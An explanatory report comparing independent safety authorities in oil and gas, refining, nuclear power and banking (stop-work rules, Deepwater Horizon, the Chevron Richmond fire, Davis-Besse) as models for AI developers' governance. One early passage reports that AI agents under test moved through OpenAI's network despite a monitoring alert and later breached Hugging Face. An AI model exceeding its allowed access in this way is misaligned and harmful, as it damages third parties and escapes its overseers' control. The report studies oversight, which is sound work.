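# Independent Safety Authority in Other Industries as a Model for AI Developers

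## What an independent safety authority is

An independent safety authority is a person or body, inside an organisation or attached to it, with the power to halt, refuse or certify work on safety grounds and some protection from those who gain when the work goes ahead. Organisations create such posts because the managers who would otherwise judge whether work is safe have a conflict of interest. The manager of a drilling job, a trading desk or an aircraft programme usually knows a great deal about its hazards, but also answers for its schedule and budget, and may have a bonus that depends on both. Even a manager acting in good faith can misjudge the risk, because people with a strong reason to reach one answer tend to find the evidence for it sufficient. If harm results, it often falls on somebody else.

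AI companies face the same conflict, since they largely decide for themselves whether to train a model, use it internally or release it. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the United States would keep to self-regulation, under an accord with no announced means of enforcement. The six companies that signed it have since made another voluntary promise, to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, described debates at these two signatories about whether to release future frontier models publicly and whether to train new ones at all. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives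 would choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Even if both companies mean this, the people who judge the danger would still bear the cost of stopping.

### Kinds of safety power

A safety officer's "authority" can mean different powers, the weakest of which is the power to advise. A surveyor may tell a house buyer that the roof will not last the winter, but the buyer can still buy the house. Advice can influence a decision, particularly when the recipient has to answer it in writing, but it does not change who makes the decision.

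A power to halt lets its holder stop an activity without anyone's agreement, as a lifeguard can order swimmers out of the water. The holder has to act on what they can see, and must recognise when a halt is needed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026 to suspicious activity, which responders traced to AI agents moving through the network during a test. The on-call staff judged that they did not need to stop the test. Weeks later, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A halt also lasts only until somebody lifts it, so whoever may order the restart holds much of the power.

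When work needs a signature to proceed, doubt and delay hold it up, whereas they let it continue when someone has to call a halt. A car owner, for example, has no valid certificate without a mechanic's signature at the annual inspection, so the mechanic does not have to order anyone off the road. The requirement also puts the pressure of the deadline on the person who signs.

Some authorities set the rules and leave most individual decisions to others. A town's building department, for example, sets the height of stair railings, and the owner of a historic house who wants to keep a lower one must ask the department for a waiver, or formal permission to depart from a safety requirement. This arrangement prevents a project team from relaxing a standard for itself when the standard becomes inconvenient. Waivers can undermine it, because a department that grants every request has in effect changed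 the rule.

Another power is to escalate past a manager. For example, a nurse who doubts a prescribed dose can bypass the ward doctor and call the consultant, who then decides. This helps to the extent that the consultant is less exposed to whatever pressure shaped the first decision, and it may not help at all if everyone up the hierarchy wants the same outcome.

Real posts combine these powers, and written policies can leave unclear which ones a post has. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers, which are published policies on the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Most of the developers used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and the researchers found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

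### What makes the holder independent

These powers are worth little if the people they inconvenience can fire whoever holds them. Organizations usually address this by having someone above those people appoint and remove the holder. This arrangement is most developed for internal auditors, the employees who check whether a company's controls work. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), makes the board responsible for hiring and firing the head of audit. The board also approves and funds the audit plan, and it can meet the head of audit without managers present.

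How a safety authority is paid matters just as much. *Changing banking for good* (2013), the report of Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, pointed to the credit rating agencies, which usually take their fees from the firms whose products they rate. An outside auditor whom an AI company chooses and pays would be in a similar position. Pay can also create a subtler problem inside a company. *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) observed that banks still paid risk-takers considerably more than the staff who controlled them, and gave the risk-taking jobs to more senior people. This gives able people who could do either job a reason to choose risk-taking over control.

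Formal reporting lines can also be misleading. Arndorfer and Minto wrote that most risk managers at banks formally report to the board, but their daily dealings are more likely to be with senior management, and over time they may come to see things as the risk-takers do.

Legal protection covers someone with safety authority who suffers for saying no. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that whistle-blowing was rare even where misconduct had been prolonged and blatant, as when banks manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate. It proposed that each bank make one named non-executive director accountable if a whistle-blower came to harm.

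Personal liability gives the holder a private reason to refuse that no manager can argue away. It has to cover what the holder failed to find out as well as what they did. The commission concluded that senior bankers knew nobody would punish them for what they could not see, and "promptly donned the blindfolds". Those who could not plead ignorance said that everyone had been party to the decision. The commission wanted every key responsibility in a bank to belong to one named senior person. If the regulator took successful action against the bank over a failure, that person would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. Reckless conduct could lead to prison.

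Finally, a regulator may support the role. It can require that the post exist, hear from its holder directly, and penalise a company that overrides the holder or denies the post resources. Arndorfer and Minto would even treat bank supervisors and external auditors as part of a bank's own system of control. The danger is that the company then stops using its own judgment. The parliamentary commission thought British banks had done this, following the letter of the rules and leaving responsibility with the regulators, who accepted narrow conformity as evidence of prudence.

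All of these protections separate the holder from the work to some degree, so the holder knows less about it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off for AI developers. An in-house audit team exposes fewer secrets to outsiders than an outside firm would, but its independence is easier to doubt. Auditors who can see technical material such as model evaluations, logs and code can give better assurance, but every extra person with that access is a security risk.

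### The three lines model

Many large organisations arrange their safety and risk roles using the three lines model. The first line is the staff who make the product or serve the customer, and who manage the risks of doing so. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance, security or quality, who support, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board.

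The model's origins are unclear, but *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) dates them to the late 1990s or early 2000s. It says the model became very popular in the years after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In July 2020, the IIA revised the model and shortened its name from "three lines of defence" to "three lines". In *The Three Lines Model*, the IIA explained that it did so partly because "defence" seemed too narrow, since auditors also advise and look ahead.

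The main criticism is that the model reassures people without controlling much. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards judged that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in British banks. The Commission found that responsibilities had blurred, that staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the front line, and that much of the system had become box-ticking. Having three layers of checking can also encourage each layer to rely on the others. A decade later, FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), a review by a standards body for financial markets, still listed siloed knowledge, disputed accountabilities and excessive duplication among the difficulties the model had contributed to.

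Arndorfer and Minto describe two cases that show how this happens. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, kept unauthorised speculative positions for more than a year. Back-office and risk staff repeatedly inquired into the irregularities his trades produced, but he gave false answers, nobody in the control functions challenged him forcefully enough, and he went on trading. At the Swiss bank UBS, internal auditors found weaknesses in the controls of the desk that traded derivatives on American mortgages. They took months to finalise their report, while the desk kept trading and the bank headed for losses that almost destroyed it.

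Case histories like these cannot show how the same banks would have fared without the three lines, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only audit. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceived risk rather than actual risk. Schuett thought that the past scandals were only weak evidence against the model, since the banks may have applied it badly, and that how a company implements the model probably matters more than whether it does.

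Another difficulty is that the model separates full independence from the power to stop a project. The IIA holds that risk and compliance specialists are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their work is part of how managers decide. On this view, even a chief risk officer who reports straight to the board is a member of management. Auditors stay independent by making no management decisions, including decisions to stop a project. They can advise and escalate, but only managers can halt or refuse a project. The auditors' independence is not assured in practice either. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) lists capture by senior management among the known limits of internal audit.

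### Seven attempts to combine power with independence

Several industries have tried to combine independence with decision-making power, which the three lines model keeps separate, by giving a real decision to someone managers cannot easily pressure. Their approaches differ widely, and some are closer to an advisory role than others.

In oil, gas, chemicals and construction, stop-work authority gives any worker the right and the duty to halt a task that poses imminent danger, without being punished for it. Nuclear operators have standing safety review committees that review changes, tests and incidents and advise management on their safety. Banks have a chief risk officer, an executive who heads risk management and should be independent of the units that take the risks. An aviation organisation names an accountable manager to its regulator, who answers for safety and controls the money it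 needs. This manager is also responsible for the safety management system, a documented set of processes for finding hazards, reducing risks and checking that the measures work.

At the aircraft maker Boeing, some employees exercised the American regulator's power to approve and certify, under an arrangement called delegated authority. The 737 MAX was a test of that arrangement. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA set up a technical authority, a line of engineers, safety officials and medical officers who control the technical requirements and are funded separately from the programmes they judge. In the European Union, a manufacturer cannot sell a batch of medicine until a named expert, the Qualified Person, has certified it.

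The same questions apply to each authority. Which of the powers does the holder have, and over what? What secures the holder's independence, in law and in daily work? When was the arrangement tested by a situation where using the power would have lost the organisation money, time or reputation? What happened then? The last two are hard to answer fairly. A crash or a bank failure brings an inquiry and a published report, while a worker who stops a job in time, or an expert who quietly refuses a batch, may leave no public trace, so the record of almost any safety authority will contain more of its failures than its successes.

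## Stop-work authority in oil, gas, chemicals and construction

On a drilling rig, in a refinery or on a building site, the first person to notice a gas leak or a frayed lifting cable may be a contractor's employee with no say over the schedule. Stop-work authority lets that person halt the job. Companies usually grant it through their own policies. Chevron's policy, which covers both drilling and refining, has four steps: stop, notify, correct and resume. When a pipe at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, began to leak in 2012, nobody used this authority to shut down the unit before the pipe burst. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) examines why. The board, a federal agency, investigates chemical accidents but cannot regulate or fine anyone.

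### The US offshore rule

For years, the American offshore regulator only encouraged companies to adopt a safety management system. It explained in the Federal Register (2013) that the Deepwater Horizon explosion of April 2010 had convinced it that every operator (the company responsible for an offshore well or platform) needed a comprehensive one. Operators had to comply with the first version of the rules by November 2011. In April 2013 the regulator, by then called the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), added stop-work authority and ultimate work authority to the rules, and operators had to comply by June 2014.

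The rules, now in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, require each operator to write stop-work procedures. These procedures, rather than the rules themselves, give all personnel, including contractors' employees, the authority and responsibility to stop work or decline a task when there is an "imminent risk or danger". The procedures must let them do this without fear of reprisal.

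The definition of imminent danger covers any condition, activity or practice that someone could reasonably expect to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. It does not specify how soon the harm must be expected, and the worker does not have to be certain that it will happen. A worker could therefore stop a job because it threatened to pollute the sea, even if nobody on board was at risk.

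Anyone told to stop work must obey immediately, including supervisors. The person in charge of the job must make sure it stops safely and in an orderly way, because abandoning a half-finished operation can also be dangerous. Any argument about whether the worker who called the stop was right comes after the work has stopped.

Only the person on the facility who holds ultimate work authority, the power to make final decisions about its operations, may restart stopped work. They must first determine that the danger has ended or that there was none, and they must put the decision in writing as soon as practicable. Two likely reasons for this rule are that a supervisor who is behind schedule could otherwise cancel a stop immediately, and that several companies often work on the same site and could give conflicting orders. The operator must make clear at all times who holds the authority, including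 when it passes from one person to another. If several rigs or platforms work together, one person must hold it over the whole operation.

The weak point in the US offshore rules is the independence of the person who decides when stopped work can restart. The operator chooses that person, and nothing in the rules shields them from production targets. The worker who stopped the job does not have to agree to the restart, and the decision can be recorded in writing afterward. Protection from reprisal is also weaker than it appears. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) can cite or fine an operator whose safety management system breaks the rules, and can begin to disqualify it from operating offshore, but the rules provide no remedy for a worker who is dismissed after stopping work.

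Outside audits provide some check on these procedures. An accredited firm must audit each operator's safety management system within two years of its introduction and every three years after that. The audit team's leader must have no affiliation with the operator, although other members may come from the operator's staff. Within 60 days, the operator must send BSEE the audit report and a plan that names the people responsible for correcting each deficiency. An amendment of 10 June 2026 revised the audit provisions but left the sections on stop-work and ultimate work authority as they were in 2013.

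Auditors can confirm that stop-work procedures exist and that workers have been trained in them, but it is harder to tell whether anyone would dare to use them. During the consultation on the 2013 rule, one commenter proposed that operators run an independent, anonymous survey at least every three years to find out. According to its Federal Register notice, BSEE saw value in the idea but left it for possible future rules.

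### The right to refuse dangerous work

Most workers have a narrower legal protection for refusing to do a dangerous task themselves. The leading American case is Whirlpool v. Marshall (1980). Two maintenance workers at an appliance factory in Ohio refused to walk on a mesh screen high above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it and died. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and gave them written reprimands. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Labor Department regulation that protects workers from punishment for such refusals.

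The law protects workers who refuse a dangerous task only under strict conditions. According to training material from ICW Group, an American insurer, the worker must genuinely believe that there is a risk of death or serious injury, and a reasonable person would have to agree. The worker must also have asked the employer to remove the danger, where possible, and the danger must be too urgent to wait for a government inspection. Workers have to judge all this on the spot, and the law may not protect them if they get any of it wrong. Even a refusal that meets every condition removes only one person from the task, and the job can continue.

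Ontario's law lets someone outside the company settle a dispute over refused work, though the process is slower than an offshore stop. The worker first reports the refusal to a supervisor, who investigates with the worker and a worker safety representative present. If the worker still has reasonable grounds to think the job is dangerous, they can keep refusing, and a government inspector investigates and decides. In the meantime, the employer may give the job to someone else but must tell that person about the refusal and the reasons for it.

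California's safety rule for oil refineries, which took effect in 2017, goes further than a right to refuse. Any worker, including a contractor's employee, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious harm. Any worker may also recommend a shutdown to the employee in charge of operating a processing unit, who may then, if qualified, shut down part or all of it. After the Richmond fire, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had recommended broader authority that would let workers and their representatives stop work they perceived as unsafe until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator stepped in. California's rule gives fewer people the power to shut down a unit, but those people know how to do it safely.

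### Deepwater Horizon

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010 killed 11 people and injured 17. BP operated the Macondo well and had hired the rig and its crew from Transocean. Company policy already allowed people on board to stop unsafe work.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* lists four failures in sequence. The cement did not seal the well off from the oil and gas around it. A pressure test failed to reveal this. The crew then did not notice that the well was flowing until oil and gas had nearly reached the surface. Finally, the blowout preventer, seabed equipment that can close a well, did not seal it long enough for the crew to regain control. People on the rig could still have stopped work during the second and third failures.

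The test works by reducing the pressure inside the well. If the seal is good, nothing flows in and the pressure stays down. On the Deepwater Horizon, the drill pipe showed pressure while a second pipe, the kill line, showed none. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) attributes the difference to fluid that lay across the blowout preventer and had probably plugged the kill line. The crew accepted the test as a success and went on replacing the heavy drilling mud, which had been holding back the oil and gas, with lighter seawater.

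Several people had enough information to object, including the drilling crew, the contractor who monitored the fluid returning from the well, and BP's representatives on the rig, one of whom discussed the test with an engineer on shore. But someone has to think a job is dangerous before they will stop it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. During the final stage, the crew were doing several things at once, and gaps in communication hid what was happening in the well.

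They also had little to check their interpretation against. Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* reported that the commission investigating the spill found no standard industry procedure for running or interpreting the test. BP and Transocean had no internal procedures for it either, and did not formally train their staff to run it. The job should not have gone ahead until the well had passed the test. Without agreed criteria for passing, the people running the job could decide for themselves what the readings meant.

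BP and Transocean gave their workers little incentive to be suspicious. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that individual performance plans at BP lacked measures of process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions from the industrial process itself. Transocean's bonuses gave process safety too little weight. The companies had also made several changes to the plan for closing the well without first assessing the hazards.

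The 2013 rule would have helped with only part of this. It makes clear who is in charge when two companies share a rig, and it prevents a casual restart. But the restart provision applies only after somebody has stopped the work, and on the Deepwater Horizon the people who could have stopped it had convinced themselves that the well was sealed.

### The Chevron Richmond fire

At about 3:50 p.m. on 6 August 2012, an operator on routine rounds at the Richmond refinery found a puddle of what looked like diesel under a pipe in the crude unit, which carries out the first step of refining. The pipe was dripping about 40 times a minute. The operator realised that it could not be isolated from the rest of the process, so stopping the flow would mean shutting down the unit. A supervisor and the shift team leader judged the leak serious, but not serious enough for a shutdown.

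About 40 people gathered at the leak over the next two and a half hours. Inspectors told them that corrosion was thinning the pipe, but that recent measurements showed enough metal to last until 2016. The group therefore suspected a local fault, such as rubbing against a support, and decided to strip the insulation to find it. When someone pulled at the insulation with a hooked pole, the pipe moved, so contractors built scaffolding to let firefighters remove the insulation by hand. The firefighters carried on after vapour appeared. Soaked insulation then caught fire a few feet from them, and they climbed down while their colleagues put it out. The crew then turned fire hoses on the remaining insulation, and liquid began to spray from the pipe.

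Managers decided only then to shut down the unit, which takes hours. A cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 people and ignited at 6:33 p.m. All of them survived, one by walking out through the flames in firefighting gear, and six employees had minor injuries. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment for breathing problems, chest pain and other complaints.

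Anyone at the leak could have invoked stop-work authority. Some told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that they had been uncomfortable with the work, and some had recommended a shutdown, but they left the decision to the managers present. One employee gave an opinion and then left: "I walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions". Another suggested stopping to reconsider, but a manager replied that this was an emergency and the job had to be done right away. Everyone else seemed to agree, and the employee did not want to "take any flack for stopping the job myself".

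Workers at Richmond had used stop-work authority successfully when someone skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong protective equipment or worked at height without proper precautions. Such stops cost little, and it is usually obvious who is right. Shutting down a crude unit costs far more, and the experts on the scene disagreed about whether a dripping pipe justified it.

The refinery had some warning that workers were reluctant to stop unsafe work. In a 2008 survey of 389 operators and mechanics, 95% thought they should stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68% said they did. By 2010, the share who thought stopping unsafe work could get people into trouble had risen from 7% to 12%. Among managers and engineers, the share who would stop anyone's unsafe work fell from 77% to 64%. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called this fall statistically significant, but only 47 managers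 and engineers had answered in 2008. Even if nothing had changed, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in nine.

The local regulator did not make the refinery act on these findings. The board thought the rupture might not have happened if someone had encouraged workers to use their stop-work authority, or found out why they had lost confidence in how the refinery maintained its equipment. The results of a compulsory survey like the one proposed for the offshore industry could also be ignored unless somebody had to respond to them.

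The refinery had also missed earlier and better chances to prevent the fire. In the ten years before it, Chevron specialists had recommended several times that the refinery either inspect every section of the pipe or replace it with a more resistant steel, but they lacked the authority and budget to make this happen. Stop-work authority did not help them because it applies to a job in progress. Managers decided what to repair at planning meetings, where the corroding pipe did not look like an emergency. In April 2010, another pipe at the refinery had leaked for two days while operators raised serious concerns, and managers shut down that unit only once the leak had become much worse.

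The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that companies should not rely on stop-work authority as a safeguard against major process accidents. Workers can use it only after other barriers have failed, when the pressure to finish is greatest, and it depends on one person being willing to contradict a group. The board preferred shutdown criteria written in advance, so that the people at a leak only have to determine whether the leak meets them. Chevron has since adopted a protocol for responding to leaks.

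A stop-work policy can shift blame from managers to workers. After a 1999 fire killed four people at the Tosco Avon refinery in California, its managers said the workers had had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The managers could have planned the job better before it began, when a delay would have cost less and nobody would have had to defy a supervisor.

### Research on when workers stop

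In a 2010 survey of 2,600 workers, mainly in oil and gas services, respondents said they stepped in on only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that they feared the other person would become angry or defensive, and doubted that they could stop the work effectively. According to an article from SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, workers also hold back because they are new to the job or crew, or because they feel pressure from colleagues who have always done the work that way.

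*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) drew on ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. It concluded that stopping work depended on procedural, social and technical circumstances as well as on willingness, so encouragement and assertiveness training alone may not be enough. The participants' reasons for hesitating included disagreement about the risk and worries about job security. An explicit stop-work policy helped, because workers could point to it as their reason. Focus groups only collect what people remember and are prepared to tell colleagues. One of the researchers, David Provan, acknowledged in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, that the team never observed a decision to stop as it happened.

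Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, observed stop-work decisions in the field. Havinga spent three months inside a water utility for a wider study of its safety management system. To study stopping work, he mainly followed six maintenance crews (ten operators in total) as they repaired leaks and burst pipes. He rode in their trucks, watched them work and asked them to explain their actions. The researchers counted a stop-work decision whenever a crew considered not finishing, or decided not to finish, a job at the assigned time with its usual members.

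On this definition, stopping was routine. Operators who worked alone handed over almost half their jobs, in whole or in part, and at least one job was stopped on more than half of the days observed. The crews usually stopped because the job could be finished another way. A different crew had better equipment or more people, the job would outlast the shift, or the repair would cut off customers' water at dinner time. The crew told the dispatchers what the job needed, and the dispatchers sent someone else later. Nobody had to win an argument or accuse a colleague of being unsafe. The operators mostly did not think of these as safety decisions, even though the new arrangement was often safer.

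Written procedures rarely led crews to stop work. Crews had to complete a checklist before hazardous tasks and were supposed to cancel the job if they could not meet a requirement. All but one of the crews said at least one item on that day's checklists was impossible. Some ticked such items anyway, some left them blank and some put a cross. They saw no point in stopping, because the next crew would arrive with the same tools and face the same impossible item. Havinga saw only one job stopped because of a checklist requirement. It was beside a railway line and needed an observer from the railway, whom the dispatchers could arrange. The operator knew the rule by heart and did not open the checklist.

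This seems to conflict with the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which wanted more formal procedures for leaks. The two can be reconciled, because the checklists failed where they demanded something no crew could do, and the railway rule worked because it came with a practical alternative. A leak protocol that sets out when and how to shut down is closer to the railway rule. Havinga and colleagues suggest writing alternative courses of action into procedures, or creating specialised teams that crews know can take over difficult work.

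Even so, the study covered only ten operators at one utility. It shows that workers in at least one organisation stop easily and often, and close observation makes its account of their reasons more credible than a questionnaire would. It cannot show how common this is elsewhere, and the researchers had no comparison group and did not measure whether the stops reduced accidents. Local supervisors arranged which crews Havinga visited, and crews may behave differently with a researcher present. The study also defines stopping work so broadly that it includes a plumber who runs out of time at the end of a shift.

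The study also provides the least evidence about the hardest decisions. When a job was urgent and no replacement crew was free, the water crews tended to carry on. Conditions at Richmond were roughly the same, since a shutdown would have taken hours and no other crew could have made the leak safe while the unit ran. On The Safety of Work, Havinga agreed that many stop-work decisions are probably difficult too. He suggested organising work so that fewer decisions become difficult, which is easier for a leaking water meter than for a crude unit or, perhaps, a long AI training run.

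## Safety review committees at nuclear power plants

Stop-work authority did not help the Chevron specialists who wanted the corroding pipe replaced, because managers made that decision at planning meetings, long before there was anything to stop. Nuclear operators have safety review committees to consider decisions of this kind, and some AI companies now have similar bodies. The committees only advise management, which makes the decisions.

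### The onsite and offsite committees

American nuclear plants have traditionally had two safety review committees. An onsite committee of the plant's own managers advises the head of the plant. An offsite committee, with members from elsewhere in the company or outside it, reviews the onsite committee's work and reports to a corporate executive.

A plant's technical specifications, the part of its licence that limits how the company runs the reactor, used to spell out who sat on safety review committees and what they reviewed. In one example from the archives of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, the onsite committee advises the station superintendent "on all matters related to nuclear safety". The superintendent also chairs the committee, and its other members are his or her subordinates: the assistant superintendent, a shift superintendent, the health physicist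 (who protects workers from radiation), and engineers for operations, maintenance, chemistry, instruments, the reactor and a few other areas.

A committee like this can still catch mistakes. A change that looks harmless to a maintenance engineer may worry a chemist, and the two meet before the work starts. The committee offers much less protection against pressure that all its members share, such as the need to finish a refuelling shutdown that is running late.

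The offsite committee is supposed to be less exposed to that pressure. Under another plant's specifications, it read the onsite group's reports and minutes and reviewed any sign of an unanticipated deficiency in the design or operation of safety-related equipment. It also oversaw audits, which had to check at least once a year whether the plant was complying with its licence conditions, whether its operators were properly trained and qualified, and whether past efforts to correct deficiencies had worked. Under ANSI N18.7, the industry standard for managing operating plants, people with line responsibility for running the plant could make up only a minority of the quorum for this kind of independent review. The drawback is that outsiders who meet a few times a year know the plant mostly from documents.

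### How the committees became compulsory

Federal regulations require every operator to have a quality assurance programme for work that affects safety. The NRC's regulatory guide *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)* (1978) describes a way to meet this requirement that NRC staff will accept, which is largely to follow the standard ANSI N18.7. The guide is not law, so an operator may propose another method. But once an operator commits to the standard in a programme that the NRC has accepted, inspectors can hold it to that commitment.

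The technical specifications bound operators more directly, because they are part of the licence. They also covered many of the same subjects earlier. Work on the first edition of the standard began in 1969, before formal quality assurance requirements for operating plants existed, according to a later edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Managerial, Administrative, and Quality Assurance Controls for the Operational Phase* (2012).

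### Which changes need the regulator's approval

Companies alter their plants all the time, and the NRC could not review every alteration in advance. A regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, sets out which changes an operator may make alone and which need a licence amendment. It refers to the plant's safety analysis report, in which the operator explains to the regulator why the plant is safe. According to the eCFR, the official online text of federal regulations, an operator may change the plant or procedures that the report describes, or run a test that it does not describe, without a licence amendment if the technical specifications do not need amending and the change meets none of the listed criteria.

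There are eight criteria. Four of them catch a change that would cause more than a minimal increase in one of the following:

- how often an accident already in the report could happen
- how likely important safety equipment is to malfunction
- the consequences of such an accident
- the consequences of such a malfunction

Two more apply if a change could create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover. The last two apply if the change would exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material, or would depart from the calculation methods the report is based on. If a change meets any of the eight criteria, the company must apply to the NRC.

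The NRC (1999) added the allowance for minimal increases when it revised the rule. Before that, an operator needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question", a term that, read literally, covered even a tiny increase in the probability of an accident.

A modification at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, illustrates the test. Workers could inspect and clean the head of the reactor vessel, its steel lid, only by reaching through small drainage holes in the structure around it. In 1990, staff requested several large access openings in that structure. Under today's rule, engineers would first check whether the openings required a change to the technical specifications, which seems unlikely. They would then ask whether the openings could weaken the structure enough for an earthquake to damage the equipment attached to it. If calculations by the existing method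 showed that the structure stayed within its limits, the openings would probably not make any accident or malfunction noticeably more likely or more severe. They would not alter the fuel, the vessel or the containment building, so the barrier limits would be unaffected. The company could then go ahead without NRC approval, provided it kept the written evaluation discussed in the NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001). If the structure passed only under a new method of calculation, the company might need the NRC's approval first.

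The rule, 10 CFR 50.59, does not cover a company's decision to leave the plant as it is. At Davis-Besse, the company cancelled the request for openings in 1992, partly because managers thought better cameras had made them unnecessary. Staff requested them again in 1994. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the company then postponed the work at least 11 times, reasoning that it was not needed for safety. None of these postponements required an evaluation under the rule, although they turned out to matter more than many changes that do.

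### Independent engineers and industry peers

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to two more kinds of review. In NUREG-0737, its list of requirements after the accident, the NRC told companies applying for new operating licences to set up an independent safety engineering group. The group needed at least five engineers who, unlike committee members, did this work full time. They worked at the plant but reported to a technical executive outside the chain of command for power production. They were to study operating experience at their own plant and elsewhere to find ways to make the plant safer.

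The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to evaluate plants. The teams include people who do similar work for other operators, so they are harder to mislead than a board of generalists. Their employers have a reason to want candid findings, because a serious accident at one plant would damage the whole industry. But INPO cannot order a plant to shut down, and it gives its evaluations to the operator in confidence, so outsiders cannot easily tell how well the system works.

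### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse was already licensed in 1979, but it set up an independent safety engineering group after an incident in 1985. It also had an offsite committee, a quality assurance department and an ombudsman for employees' concerns. All of them had some chance to notice that the reactor vessel head was corroding.

High-pressure water carries heat away from the reactor's fuel, and boric acid in the water helps control the nuclear reaction. Metal nozzles for the control rods pass through the vessel head. When a nozzle cracks, water escapes and flashes to steam, leaving behind boric acid that can quickly corrode carbon steel under some conditions.

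On 5 March 2002, during a refuelling outage, a nozzle tipped as workers withdrew the machine they had used to repair it. Much of the steel beside it was missing, leaving a cavity that covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through the full thickness of the carbon steel, more than six and a half inches, to a stainless steel lining. The lining was about three-eighths of an inch thick, according to the NRC, and was meant to resist corrosion, not to hold in the reactor's cooling water. If it had failed, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems.

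The NRC prompted this inspection. After dangerous cracks turned up at another plant, it recommended in 2001 that plants at high risk inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next scheduled outage in the spring. NRC staff began preparing an order to shut the plant, but after FirstEnergy supplied more information, they let it run until 16 February 2002.

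Plant staff had seen signs of the problem for years. In 1996, an engineer reported that only 50–60% of the head was visible through the drainage holes. During the 2000 outage, a video inspection found so much boric acid that the camera got stuck in it, and staff described "mountains" and "piles". Much of it was reddish brown, a sign of corroding steel. Workers began washing the head with pressurized hot water, but somebody removed the equipment after the first day without consulting the engineer in charge. The head went back to the reactor that same day, as scheduled, with acid still on it. One manager told the task force that the schedule was a factor in the decision not to finish the cleaning.

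Boric acid was also fouling air coolers and the filters of a radiation monitor inside the containment building. In 2001, the offsite committee, called the nuclear review board, noted that an active leak of reactor coolant was fouling the coolers. The task force found that this added nothing, because the plant's staff already knew it. One reason may be that the company did not usually bring the board to the plant during outages, when workers opened the reactor and inspected the head. The FirstEnergy executive Lew Myers described this practice at a meeting in August 2002 and explained that everyone was too busy during outages (transcript in NRC, 2002).

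The safety engineering group had also looked into the leak. In August 1999, it judged the plant's overall response appropriate but criticised the lack of ownership of the procedure for managing leaks. The task force saw no improvement as a result, and the next major search for the leak was less thorough. Shortly before the 2000 outage, managers asked the group whether they could postpone the access openings again. Mario DeStefano, one of the company's investigators, told the August meeting that the engineers had "felt uneasy about it". They asked whether the work could be done sooner, then agreed that it was not needed right away. Jack Grobe, who chaired the NRC's oversight panel, concluded that even this group had focused on production. DeStefano agreed, but only about that instance, and added that the group did not appear often in the documents he had seen.

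The group's place in the company may partly explain this. It reported at first to the plant's nuclear engineering manager, and from 1993 to a director responsible for nuclear assurance. In 2000, the company disbanded it and gave its work to the quality assurance department. That department's audit of the 2000 outage praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the head, but the auditors relied on a written report and did not look at the head, watch the cleaning or view the videotapes. The same department had warned senior managers in 1999 that the plant kept having the same problems and was bad at finding their causes, but Myers admitted that they "didn't do much with that".

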